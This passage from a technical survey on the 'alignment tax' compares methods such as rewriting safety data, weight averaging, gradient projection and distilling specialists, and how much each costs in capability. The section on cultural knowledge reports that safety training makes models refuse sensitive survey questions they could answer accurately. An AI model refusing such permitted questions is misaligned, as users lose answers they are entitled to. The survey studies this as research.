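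The SafeChain losses are less certain. For s1.1-32B, the GPQA loss is about two standard errors, the MATH500 loss is about three, and the ten-point AIME loss amounts to only three problems. A second model answered just two fewer GPQA questions correctly. The third, LIMO-32B, lost 8.1 points on GPQA, and its share of harmful answers rose from 29.5% to 30.5%.

Huang and colleagues' experiment does not establish their claim that there "seems to be an unavoidable trade-off" when safety training follows reasoning training. DirectRefusal contains no ordinary questions, and every example shows the model thinking briefly, so the model could have learned to think briefly about physics as well. Training another copy on harmless questions with equally short thoughts would show how much of the loss comes from brevity and how much from learning to refuse.

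### Safety data in the model's own words

Several 2026 papers attribute part of the alignment tax to training on safety answers that other models or people wrote in a style unfamiliar to the model being trained.

Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*, tested this by having the model rewrite each safety example's reasoning and final answer in its own words before they trained it on the data. They kept the original text if a rewrite ran past 5,000 tokens or commented on the task instead of doing it.

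They fine-tuned s1.1-7B, a smaller relative of the model in *Safety Tax*, on three safety datasets in both versions. The reasoning column averages four tests and the safety column averages three:

| Safety data | Reasoning, original data | Reasoning, rewritten data | Safety, original data | Safety, rewritten data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.8 | – | 38.3 | – |
| DirectRefusal | 18.5 | 48.7 | 99.5 | 96.3 |
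| STAR-1 | 40.7 | 44.1 | 98.4 | 98.1 |
| R1-ACT | 21.1 | 42.3 | 98.4 | 98.4 |

Rewriting removed 77% of the tax for DirectRefusal (30 points), 58% for R1-ACT (21 points) and 20% for STAR-1 (3.4 points), leaving losses of 9 to 16 points. The first two improvements are far larger than noise from the questions. STAR-1 improved overall, but its score on MMLU-Pro, a broad knowledge test, fell from 11.0 to 7.6, a difference of about 400 questions.

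The MMLU-Pro scores also suggest that lost reasoning ability doesn't explain the whole tax. After training on the original R1-ACT data, the model scored 4.3%, below what random guessing would get on questions that mostly have ten options. Many responses probably either had no valid answer that the grader could find or reached the 5,000-token limit before giving one.

Rewriting can change the length and content of an example as well as its style, so the comparison doesn't isolate style. Still, Xie and colleagues found that reasoning scores fell as they added more of the original safety data and rose as they increased the share of rewritten examples. They also found that ten safety examples were enough to produce effective refusals. Much of the usual training on 1,000 examples may therefore lower reasoning scores with little benefit.

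Other researchers have the model write its own safety examples from scratch. In *ThinkSafe*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) steer a frozen copy of the model towards refusing harmful requests, use a safety classifier to discard bad responses, and fine-tune the model on the rest. They argue that the model's own acceptable answers require the smallest change in its output probabilities. *RL's Razor* makes a similar argument, that staying near the starting model protects other skills.

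Self-written examples are limited because they stay fixed while the model changes. *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) instead trains on answers that the model samples during training, with each token guided by a teacher that sees extra information in its prompt. Averaged over five model configurations, this method did best on both safety and reasoning, followed by ThinkSafe and then by SafeChain's answers, which come from an outside model. This supports the idea that the training method matters as well as the wording of the examples, though the average could hide exceptions.

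### An unchanged task and a badly damaged one

Detecting small losses requires more careful tests than any of these papers ran. Yuan runs such a test in *The Alignment Tax Is Graded*, although the training targets preferred answers rather than safety. Yuan first fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on questions about company filings, then trained it with a form of DPO on 549 pairs of answers. About two thirds of the pairs favoured a long analytical answer over a shorter one without its figures and dates, and the rest favoured a call to the right software tool over a call to the wrong one.

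Yuan repeated the DPO stage with eight seeds and tested three tasks, each with 160 questions. The model had to extract three facts from a passage, write a tool call in a fixed data format, or sort a request into one of five categories by giving a bare label. The last column of the table applies Yuan's five-point equivalence margin:

| Task | Before | After | Change | 90% interval over seeds | 90% interval over questions | Result |
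|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extracting facts | 97.5 | 97.0 | −0.6 | −2.1 to +1.0 | −1.8 to +0.9 | Equivalent |
| Writing tool calls | 98.8 | 95.2 | −3.5 | −4.6 to −2.5 | −5.3 to −2.0 | Not shown |
| Sorting requests | 93.8 | 63.6 | −30.2 | −35.7 to −24.7 | −34.9 to −25.5 | Large loss |

The average change of −11.4 points is not representative of any of the three tasks. The tool-call result narrowly missed equivalence because five questions accounted for 28 of the 45 new errors across the eight runs. Another sample of questions could easily have produced a larger loss.

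Yuan's scoring rules kept a change in naming from being mistaken for a loss of skill. Partway through training, the model often changed how it named a section of a filing, so that its answer and the reference differed only in form, such as "Item 1" versus "1". Exact-match grading put the extraction score at 61.6, an apparent drop of 36 points, while a rule that treated the two forms as the same put it at 98.8. Yuan had set this rule before the main study, so it could not have been invented to excuse a bad result.

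The grading also separated unreadable answers from wrong ones. On the sorting task, the model sometimes invented labels, such as "TOTAL_REVENUES_2023_Q2". Invented labels fell from 19.6% of answers at one point to 10.6% at the end, while valid but incorrect labels rose to 25.8%. Most of the final loss therefore came from choosing the wrong category.

All eight seeds lost between 17 and 45 points on the sorting task, so a single run could have given a misleading picture of the loss. Yuan suggests that training on long answers may have hurt the task that needs the shortest ones, but doesn't claim to have shown this. Three tasks are too few to test the idea, and performance on the extraction task held up even though the preference data contained no examples of it.

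### Refusals and lost knowledge

A model can refuse more questions without knowing less. *How Safety Training Suppresses Cultural Knowledge in LLMs* (Zahraei, Tur and colleagues, 2026) tests 26 models on survey questions from 16 countries in the Middle East and North Africa. It treats 29 of the questions as sensitive, including those on gender equality and religious tolerance. Accuracy ranges from 1, for an answer that matches the average in that country's survey, to 0, for an answer as far from the average as the scale allows.

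They could follow one model, OLMo-32B, through three stages of post-training. The last column below counts each refusal as an accuracy of zero:

| Stage | Refusals on sensitive questions | Accuracy of answers given | Accuracy counting refusals as zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 9.3% | 0.599 | 0.54 |
| DPO | 18.6% | 0.670 | 0.55 |
| Reinforcement learning | 35.7% | 0.667 | 0.43 |

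Between the first stage and the last, refusals almost quadrupled, while the model's remaining answers became somewhat more accurate. Whether this counts as a tax depends on how refusals are scored. The score rises by 0.07 if they are left out and falls by 0.11 if they count as zero.

The gain could partly reflect a tendency to refuse questions that the model would have answered badly. To test this, Zahraei and colleagues examined the probabilities that models assigned to the possible answers when they refused. Across models, the answers implied by these probabilities had an average accuracy of 0.718, compared with 0.690 for answers the models gave freely. The difference is small, and the average advantage did not hold up on a broader set of sensitive questions.

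A direct intervention gives better evidence that the knowledge survived. The researchers could move a model's refusal rate from 0% to 100% by changing one pattern in its internal activity, and when they removed the pattern, the model gave the suppressed answer.

The researchers classed 11 of the 29 sensitive questions as cases where models suppressed fairly accurate answers, and another nine as cases where models answered readily but inaccurately. Asking models how an average person from the country would reply recovered some of the suppressed answers, but better prompting can't supply knowledge that a model lacks.

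Zahraei and colleagues use "safety tax" to mean the refusal rate on sensitive questions minus the refusal rate on harmless ones. For instruction-tuned models, this was 23.9% minus 12.4%, or 11.5 percentage points. The losses in *Safety Tax* are drops in reasoning scores, so they are not comparable with this figure.

### Is the cost inherent?

Safety training lowers some scores by working as intended. A model that refuses to explain dangerous chemistry will lose marks on a chemistry test that asks about it. Bai and colleagues found a similar conflict in their reward models. Those trained only to recognise helpful answers did much worse than chance at recognising harmless ones, and vice versa.

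A more general argument that the tax is inherent is that safety training changes weights that capabilities also depend on. Yuan cites a 2026 account by Young that treats the tax as the part of the safety update that overlaps with the weight directions important for capability. Under this account, some tax is unavoidable if there is always some overlap. The losses that remained after both PPO-ptx and rewriting are consistent with this, although a better remedy might have removed them.

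The opposing view is that the alignment tax comes from narrow data and from doing safety training separately, after the model has learned its other skills. The best evidence is how much the tax shrinks when researchers change the method. In Tülu 3, including safety data in a broad training mixture raised the safety score by 18 points and changed every other score by less than two. Training reasoning models on DirectRefusal alone lowered their capability scores by 15 points or more.

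Sun and colleagues combine the two kinds of training and remove the conflict between them at each step. If g_S is the gradient for safety and g_R the gradient for reasoning, they conflict when g_S · g_R is negative. In that case the method replaces g_S with:

g_S − [ (g_S · g_R) / (g_R · g_R) ] × g_R

For example, let g_S be (1, −1) and g_R be (0, 1). Their dot product is −1, so the corrected safety gradient is (1, −1) + (0, 1), or (1, 0). The safety update no longer changes the second weight, because the two gradients have opposite signs there.

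Sun and colleagues report that their method improves safety without compromising general reasoning in models from 1.5 to 671 billion parameters, and they say it effectively eliminates the alignment tax. The mathematics supports a weaker claim, because the method's correction removes harm to reasoning only to a first approximation, and small errors can still accumulate over many training steps. The method also trains on reasoning problems alongside the safety prompts, which could protect reasoning even without the correction.

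Adding alignment data during pretraining can still lower capability scores. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) added synthetic documents about well-behaved AI systems to the pretraining data of a 6.9-billion-parameter model, making up about 1% of the total. The rate at which the model chose harmful actions in test scenarios fell from 45% to 9%. Its average score on seven capability tests fell by at most 4 points across their experiments. They call this a minimal safety tax, but a four-point fall in the average is a net loss of 28 points summed across the seven tests.

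The evidence suggests that the largest taxes are avoidable, because researchers have achieved similar safety scores with much smaller ones. It does not settle whether a tax of one or two points always remains. Ruling that out would take an equivalence test with a narrow margin, thousands of questions and several training runs. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation and safety failures, recommends measuring safety and usefulness together instead of assuming that one must reduce the other.

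The results for the largest models are encouraging but limited. The biggest model that Sun and colleagues trained has 671 billion parameters, the same size as DeepSeek-R1, a widely used reasoning model. Zahraei and colleagues found that GPT-5 refused sensitive questions barely more often than harmless ones, and that it answered the sensitive questions most accurately of the 26 models. But they could not measure how much capability GPT-5 had lost in alignment training, because that requires a version from before the training. OpenAI could make the comparison with its own checkpoints.

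## Choosing between objectives with data mixtures and weight averaging

A team that has measured an alignment tax, or a coding loss from mathematics data, still has to decide whether the gain is worth the loss. To compare its options, the team can write each model's scores as a vector, an ordered list such as (MATH, HumanEval, IFEval), before averaging them.

Model A dominates model B if A scores at least as high on every benchmark and higher on at least one. The candidate models that no other candidate dominates form the Pareto front. Moving from one model on the front to another always trades some of one skill for some of another.

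### What a weighted average can't select

A suite average weights every evaluation equally, and other weights favour other models on the Pareto front. If every weight is positive, no other model dominates the one with the highest weighted average, because a model that did would have a higher average.

However, some undominated models never come first under any weights. Suppose that model A gains (10, 0) on two skills, model B gains (0, 10) and model C gains (4, 4). Neither A nor B dominates C. If the first skill has weight w and the second has weight 1 − w, the weighted gains are:

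A: 10w  B: 10(1 − w)  C: 4

For any w, at least one of A and B scores 5 or more, so C always loses. If C had gained (6, 6), it would win for any w between 0.4 and 0.6.

C loses because it lies below the straight line between A and B. A company that sent each request to A or B at random would get an average gain of (5, 5), which is better than C on both skills. But random routing doesn't help a team that must release a single model, or a user whose task needs both skills at once.

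Another rule is to maximise the target score without letting any other score fall by more than a set margin. Suppose the margin is one point, and the current model matches the starting model on the first skill and beats it by five points on the second. Replacing the current model with A would lose five points on the second skill, so A fails. C loses only one point and beats B on the first skill, so the rule selects C. The rule's weakness is that it ignores a loss of 0.9 points but rejects any model that loses 1.1, however large the gain on the target.

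Noise makes the front look more crowded than it is. Suppose 20 equally good models have scores on 12 benchmarks that differ only by independent chance errors. Any given model has a 1 in 4,096 chance of beating another on all 12, so practically all 20 will appear to be on the front. The fact that no other model beats a model on every test in a long list is therefore only weak evidence in its favour.

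Noise also makes the margin less reliable. If 11 non-target scores each have a standard error of one point, a harmless dataset will appear to lower at least one of them by more than a one-point margin about 85% of the time. A dataset that truly lowers one benchmark score by two points will still pass on that benchmark 16% of the time. An equivalence test protects better against real losses.

### Searching for a data mixture

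The most direct way to move along the front is to change how much of each kind of data the model trains on. Testing each new mixture requires a training run, so automatic methods train models on a limited number of mixtures and predict how others would perform.

*RegMix* (2024) trains small models on very different pretraining mixtures (one has 42% scientific papers, another 55% web text), then fits a regression that predicts the result from each source's share of the mixture. CLIMB (2025) first groups the data by meaning, then predicts accuracy on the target from each group's share.

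CLIVO, the method that Wang and colleagues developed for vision-language models, replaces the regression with a search by gradient:

1. A program sorts 8 million training examples into 100 clusters by meaning.
2. The team trains 128 trial models on different mixtures and scores them on the target benchmarks.
3. It also trains one "expert" briefly on each cluster. To imitate a model trained on a mixture with shares w₁ to w₁₀₀, it averages the experts' weights in those proportions.
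4. From 10,000 candidate examples, it picks the 64 on which the imitations' training losses best track the trial models' real scores, and gives each example a weight.
5. It adjusts all 100 shares by gradient descent to lower the weighted loss on those 64 examples.
6. It draws 100,000 examples in the final proportions and trains a real model on them.

The table compares the methods at the same budget of 100,000 examples. The searches produce a different mixture for each column, so only the rows for the random mixture and the full data each describe a single model.

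| Data | General visual questions | Documents and charts | Knowledge | All seven benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random mixture | 63.6 | 77.7 | 60.1 | 66.6 |
| RegMix | 62.9 | 79.1 | 59.8 | 67.0 |
| CLIMB | 65.4 | 77.8 | 61.4 | 67.5 |
| CLIVO | 67.3 | 79.6 | 61.8 | 68.1 |
| All 8 million examples | 69.2 | 80.9 | 63.8 | 71.0 |

Across all seven benchmarks, CLIVO beat the random mixture by 1.5 points, CLIMB by 0.9 and RegMix by 0.4. The 1.5-point gain is well outside the spread between repeated runs, and the 0.4-point gain is borderline. The comparison may disadvantage the two older methods, because Wang and colleagues ran both in adapted forms and limited CLIMB to a single round of search.

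Much of CLIVO's gain may come from trying many mixtures. The best of the 128 trial models scored 67.9, only 0.2 points below the final result, after half as many training steps. That score is somewhat inflated because it is the highest of 128, but a team without the resources for the full method could probably get most of the benefit by keeping its best trial mixture.

The model tuned for all seven benchmarks scored 1.5 points lower on general visual questions than the model tuned for those questions alone. It also trailed the models specialized for knowledge by 0.9 points and for documents and charts by 0.7, although the last gap is close to the noise between runs.

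An automatic search for a data mixture protects only the skills in its objective. When the target was general visual questions, CLIVO gave 73% of the training budget to one cluster of short visual questions and nothing to a cluster about marking the positions of objects. The team scored the trial models and the final models on the same benchmarks, none of which would obviously reveal a loss in locating objects. A developer who uses such a search needs held-out and non-target tests even more than one who mixes data by hand.

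### Averaging the weights before and after training

Weight averaging needs no further training. If θ_before and θ_after are the model's weights before and after a training stage, the averaged model is:

θ = a × θ_after + (1 − a) × θ_before

With a = 0.2, a weight that training moved from 1.0 to 1.5 ends up at 1.1. Raising a from 0 to 1 gives a series of models between the old and new models, and each requires only an evaluation.

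In *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF*, Lin, Lin and colleagues (2023) measured the tradeoff between reward and performance on other tasks. They had a 3-billion-parameter model write several answers to each prompt, fine-tuned it on the answer that a reward model rated highest, and repeated the process. As the reward rose, translation and reading comprehension got steadily worse, while commonsense reasoning improved and then declined.

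The team then tried early stopping, penalties on weight changes, LoRA, weight averaging and other remedies at different strengths, and plotted reward against capability for each. Every remedy that reduced the tax also reduced the reward. Weight averaging kept more capability than nearly all the others at the same reward. It also beat mixing in pretraining text on two of three benchmarks, even with four times as much of that text as alignment data.

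Averaging only the first third of the layers improved both reward and capability. Lin and colleagues suggest that early layers handle basic features, such as the representation of words, that both kinds of task need. Their layer-wise method therefore divides the layers into three groups with separate values of a, fixes the mean of these values, and searches for the combination with the highest reward. This improved the measured tradeoff between reward and capability. Using nine groups raised the reward further but lowered reading comprehension, probably because the search overfitted to the reward.

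They also applied the layer-wise method to two released 7-billion-parameter chat models, with a mean a of 0.2. All four scores rose in both models, though some by as little as 0.1 points. In Zephyr-7B-β, for example, the AlpacaEval win rate rose from 8.1% to 9.3% and reading comprehension from 37.5 to 38.9. The higher win rates are surprising because, by the formula, a = 0.2 keeps only a fifth of the change that alignment training made.

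Thede and colleagues, by contrast, found that legal gains came with losses elsewhere when they used CapTrack to test models fine-tuned on legal data. They merged each fine-tuned model with its original using TIES, a method that keeps only the largest weight changes. Giving the fine-tuned model a larger share improved legal scores but increased the losses elsewhere. With LoRA, larger added matrices or a higher learning rate had the same effect. The team also compared six merging settings, including plain averaging, on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, and none avoided this tradeoff.

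These results conflict less than they appear to. Lin and colleagues mainly claim that averaging gives a better tradeoff curve than other remedies, and their curves still slope downwards. Thede and colleagues show that moving along such a curve lowers target performance, but they did not compare merging with early stopping or penalties at equal legal skill, so they did not test whether merging gives a better curve.

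Their evidence about lost legal skill also comes mostly from one model. Fine-tuning had raised the LegalBench score of the 8-billion-parameter Llama by 9.6%, but it raised the scores of the medium-sized Qwen and Gemma by only 1.2% and 1.5%, so those two had little gain to lose. Averaging can also fail outright, as Harmon and colleagues found with OpenThinker3. Averaging takes little enough compute to try after any training stage, but a team should test the averaged model as thoroughly as a newly trained one.

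### Restricting the updates

Gradient projection intervenes during training, by removing the part of each update that would affect chosen skills. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* applies it to safety training. The program computes a gradient on a small set of examples for each skill it should protect, here about 200 on helpfulness and 200 on truthfulness. It converts these gradients into perpendicular directions u₁ and u₂, each of length one, and changes every safety gradient g to:

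g − (g · u₁) u₁ − (g · u₂) u₂

Suppose the model has three weights, the gradients for the protected skills are (1, 0, 0) and (1, 1, 0), and the safety gradient is (3, 4, 2). Subtracting the second protected gradient's overlap with the first leaves (0, 1, 0). Removing the components along (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0) from the safety gradient leaves (0, 0, 2), so the update changes only the third weight.

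To a first approximation, this update leaves the training loss on the protected examples unchanged. Unlike Sun and colleagues' correction, it applies even when the safety update would have helped a protected skill, so it gives up some possible gains. The protected directions change as the model does, so the program recalculates them every 5 steps in DPO and every 30 in supervised fine-tuning.

The paper tests the method with 10,000 safety examples. Averaging its published scores for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, after supervised fine-tuning and then DPO, gives:

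| Training | Mean of four safety tests | Mean of six general tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | 62.7 | 49.3 |
| Ordinary | 79.7 | 43.1 |
| Ordinary, then weight averaging | 72.7 | 48.2 |
| LoRA | 80.1 | 32.8 |
| Ordinary, with general data added | 69.2 | 48.0 |
| Gradient projection | 80.0 | 47.9 |

On these two means, projection dominates ordinary training, and weight averaging dominates adding general data. The other four models are on the Pareto front, but LoRA is there only because of a 0.1-point lead in safety, which is too small to meet any sensible margin. It scores 15 points lower than projection on the general tests.

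Projection gives higher results than ordinary training on eight of the ten separate scores, including IFEval at 57.7 against 43.3, but lower results on two safety scores. The score on a safety test based on WildChat falls from 59.4 to 45.8, and the other falls by 5.4 points. For the Qwen model, projection raises the general mean from 51.8 to 55.0 and lowers the safety mean from 88.4 to 87.8. Both results are good trades for most purposes, though the choice depends on how much the team cares about the kind of request in the WildChat test.

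The paper's summary exaggerates the improvement. It reports that projection raised the Llama model's "average gain" from 19.7% to 33.0%, but this is a mean of relative changes. On SimpleQA, a factual test on which the original model scored only 1.9, projection raised the score from 0.28 to 3.28. Those three points account for more than the whole increase in the average gain.

Projection protects only the skills that its examples represent. In an experiment with Qwen, protecting only truthfulness kthe SimpleQA score at 3.2 after DPO, compared with 1.9 when protecting only helpfulness. Computing the extra gradients also slowed training. Supervised fine-tuning took 2 hours 56 minutes with projection and 1 hour 49 minutes without it, though adding general data took even longer, at over four hours.

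### Training specialists and combining them

If skills interfere during training, a team can train a specialist for each and combine the specialists afterwards. According to *Effective Distillation to Hybrid xLSTM Architectures* (2026), DeepSeek-V3.2 was made by fine-tuning one model on specialists' answers, and Command A by merging specialists' weights. The *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes combining twelve specialists by distillation, and the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes combining two in the same way, one for reasoning and agent tasks and the other for helpfulness and safety.

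In this kind of distillation, a single student model generates its own answer to each prompt. The specialist model for that subject then assigns a probability to each token in the answer, and training moves the student's probabilities towards the specialist's. *Beyond Teacher Assignment* (2026) lists several recent frontier models that use this method.

Gao, Chi and colleagues (2026), in *Open-MOPD*, compared ways of combining specialists in a 3-billion-parameter model. They fine-tuned it on mathematics, code and instruction following together, then used reinforcement learning to make a specialist for each:

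| Model | Mathematics | Code | Instruction following | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared starting model | 18.0 | 17.6 | 41.5 | 25.7 |
| Three separate specialists | 24.2 | 21.7 | 51.1 | 32.4 |
| Joint reinforcement learning | 21.6 | 18.8 | 46.5 | 29.0 |
| Plain average of the specialists' weights | 20.0 | 19.8 | 43.9 | 27.9 |
| Scaled sum of the specialists' weight changes | 22.3 | 22.4 | 46.6 | 30.5 |
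| Ordinary distillation | 21.3 | 19.3 | 43.6 | 28.1 |
| Rebalanced distillation | 22.4 | 21.7 | 49.6 | 31.2 |

Ordinary distillation recovered only 36% of the specialists' gain over the starting model, and instruction following fell furthest behind. Gao and colleagues found an imbalance in the training signal, though a developer could easily have concluded that the model was too small for all three skills. Instruction-following prompts made up 20% of the total, but their answers were so short that they supplied only 1% of the tokens. Because the objective adds up over tokens, mathematics and code dominated it.

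The team gave each subject a fairer share of the training signal, shifted weight towards whichever subject was furthest behind its specialist, and recomputed the student's probabilities before each update. All three scores rose and recovery reached 83%, so most of the apparent conflict had come from the training recipe.

Merging weights did surprisingly well for a method with no extra training, but only with a suitable scale. The scaled sum is:

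θ = θ_start + λ × [(θ₁ − θ_start) + (θ₂ − θ_start) + (θ₃ − θ_start)]

Plain averaging of three specialists is the same formula with λ = 1/3, so it shrinks each specialist's change to a third of its size. With five specialists, it shrinks each change to a fifth. *To Mix or To Merge* (2026) combined five specialists made from a 4-billion-parameter model. Plain averaging scored 53.7 across nine benchmarks, and a scaled sum scored 60.2.

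That paper found little conflict between skills. Joint reinforcement learning on all five subjects averaged 61.2 and distillation 61.6, a difference too small to rank them. Joint training took only 58% as many GPU-hours. But it made the model worse at judging its own solutions, a loss that didn't show up in any of the nine benchmarks. When judging from the full reasoning, the jointly trained model scored 58.1, compared with 83.3 before reinforcement learning. The distilled model scored 81.0 and the best merged model 82.3.

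At a larger scale, *From Production Traffic to Post-Training* (2026) compared merging with joint training on 32-billion-parameter models. Merging scored higher on a Russian test of tool use (66.0 to 60.9), while joint training scored 0.7 points higher on the company's chat test. One reason the paper gives for preferring merging is that joint training needs a new search for the right balance whenever the company adds a skill.

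Averaging weights becomes unreliable when the specialist models' weights have diverged too far. Morrison and colleagues averaged the weights of models they had trained separately for mathematics, code, tool use and safety. The merged model scored 36.9 across seven categories, but 6.5 when the specialists had also trained further on documents in their fields. Keeping the specialists' layers separate and training a small router to choose between them for each token gave 49.1. Retraining one model on all the post-training data gave 47.8, and also repeating the document training gave 50.5.

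Compared with the retrained model without document training, the routed model scored higher on mathematics (56.2 against 48.7) and code (49.9 against 43.6), but lower on chat (38.7 against 43.9). It is also much larger, with five sets of the main layers. *Strong Starts, Simple Recipes* (2026) combines two of these ideas for models that accept images, by merging the specialists' weights and then using the specialists to teach the merged model.

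### When a trade is real

A measured front shows only what someone has achieved so far, so failed attempts to move past it can't prove that a trade is unavoidable. One model beyond the front, like the one from the rebalanced distillation, is enough to prove that the trade was avoidable.

The exception is when two tests directly contradict each other. If one test gives credit only for refusing a certain prompt and another only for answering it, a model's two scores on that prompt can't add up to more than 100%, however it is trained. Changing the prompt can resolve some of these conflicts, for example by specifying whether the answer should be short or detailed, but for the rest, someone has to decide how the model should behave.

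For other tradeoffs, a team can compare the combined model with separate specialists trained from the same starting model. If the specialists do no better, combining the skills has not hurt performance. If they do better, the team can try rebalancing the training signal, merging with a different scale, or distillation. If a gap larger than the noise remains after these attempts in repeated runs, the team can treat it as real when planning for that model size and budget.

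Even then, the attempts may share a flaw. In the experiments by Morrison and colleagues, the original model scored 48.9 on chat, and every combined or retrained model scored between 5.9 and 43.9. This loss may not be an unavoidable tradeoff between chat and the four new skills, because none of the new specialists targeted chat, and the original model had received reinforcement learning for precise instruction following. Adding a chat specialist would be a sensible next experiment before accepting the loss.
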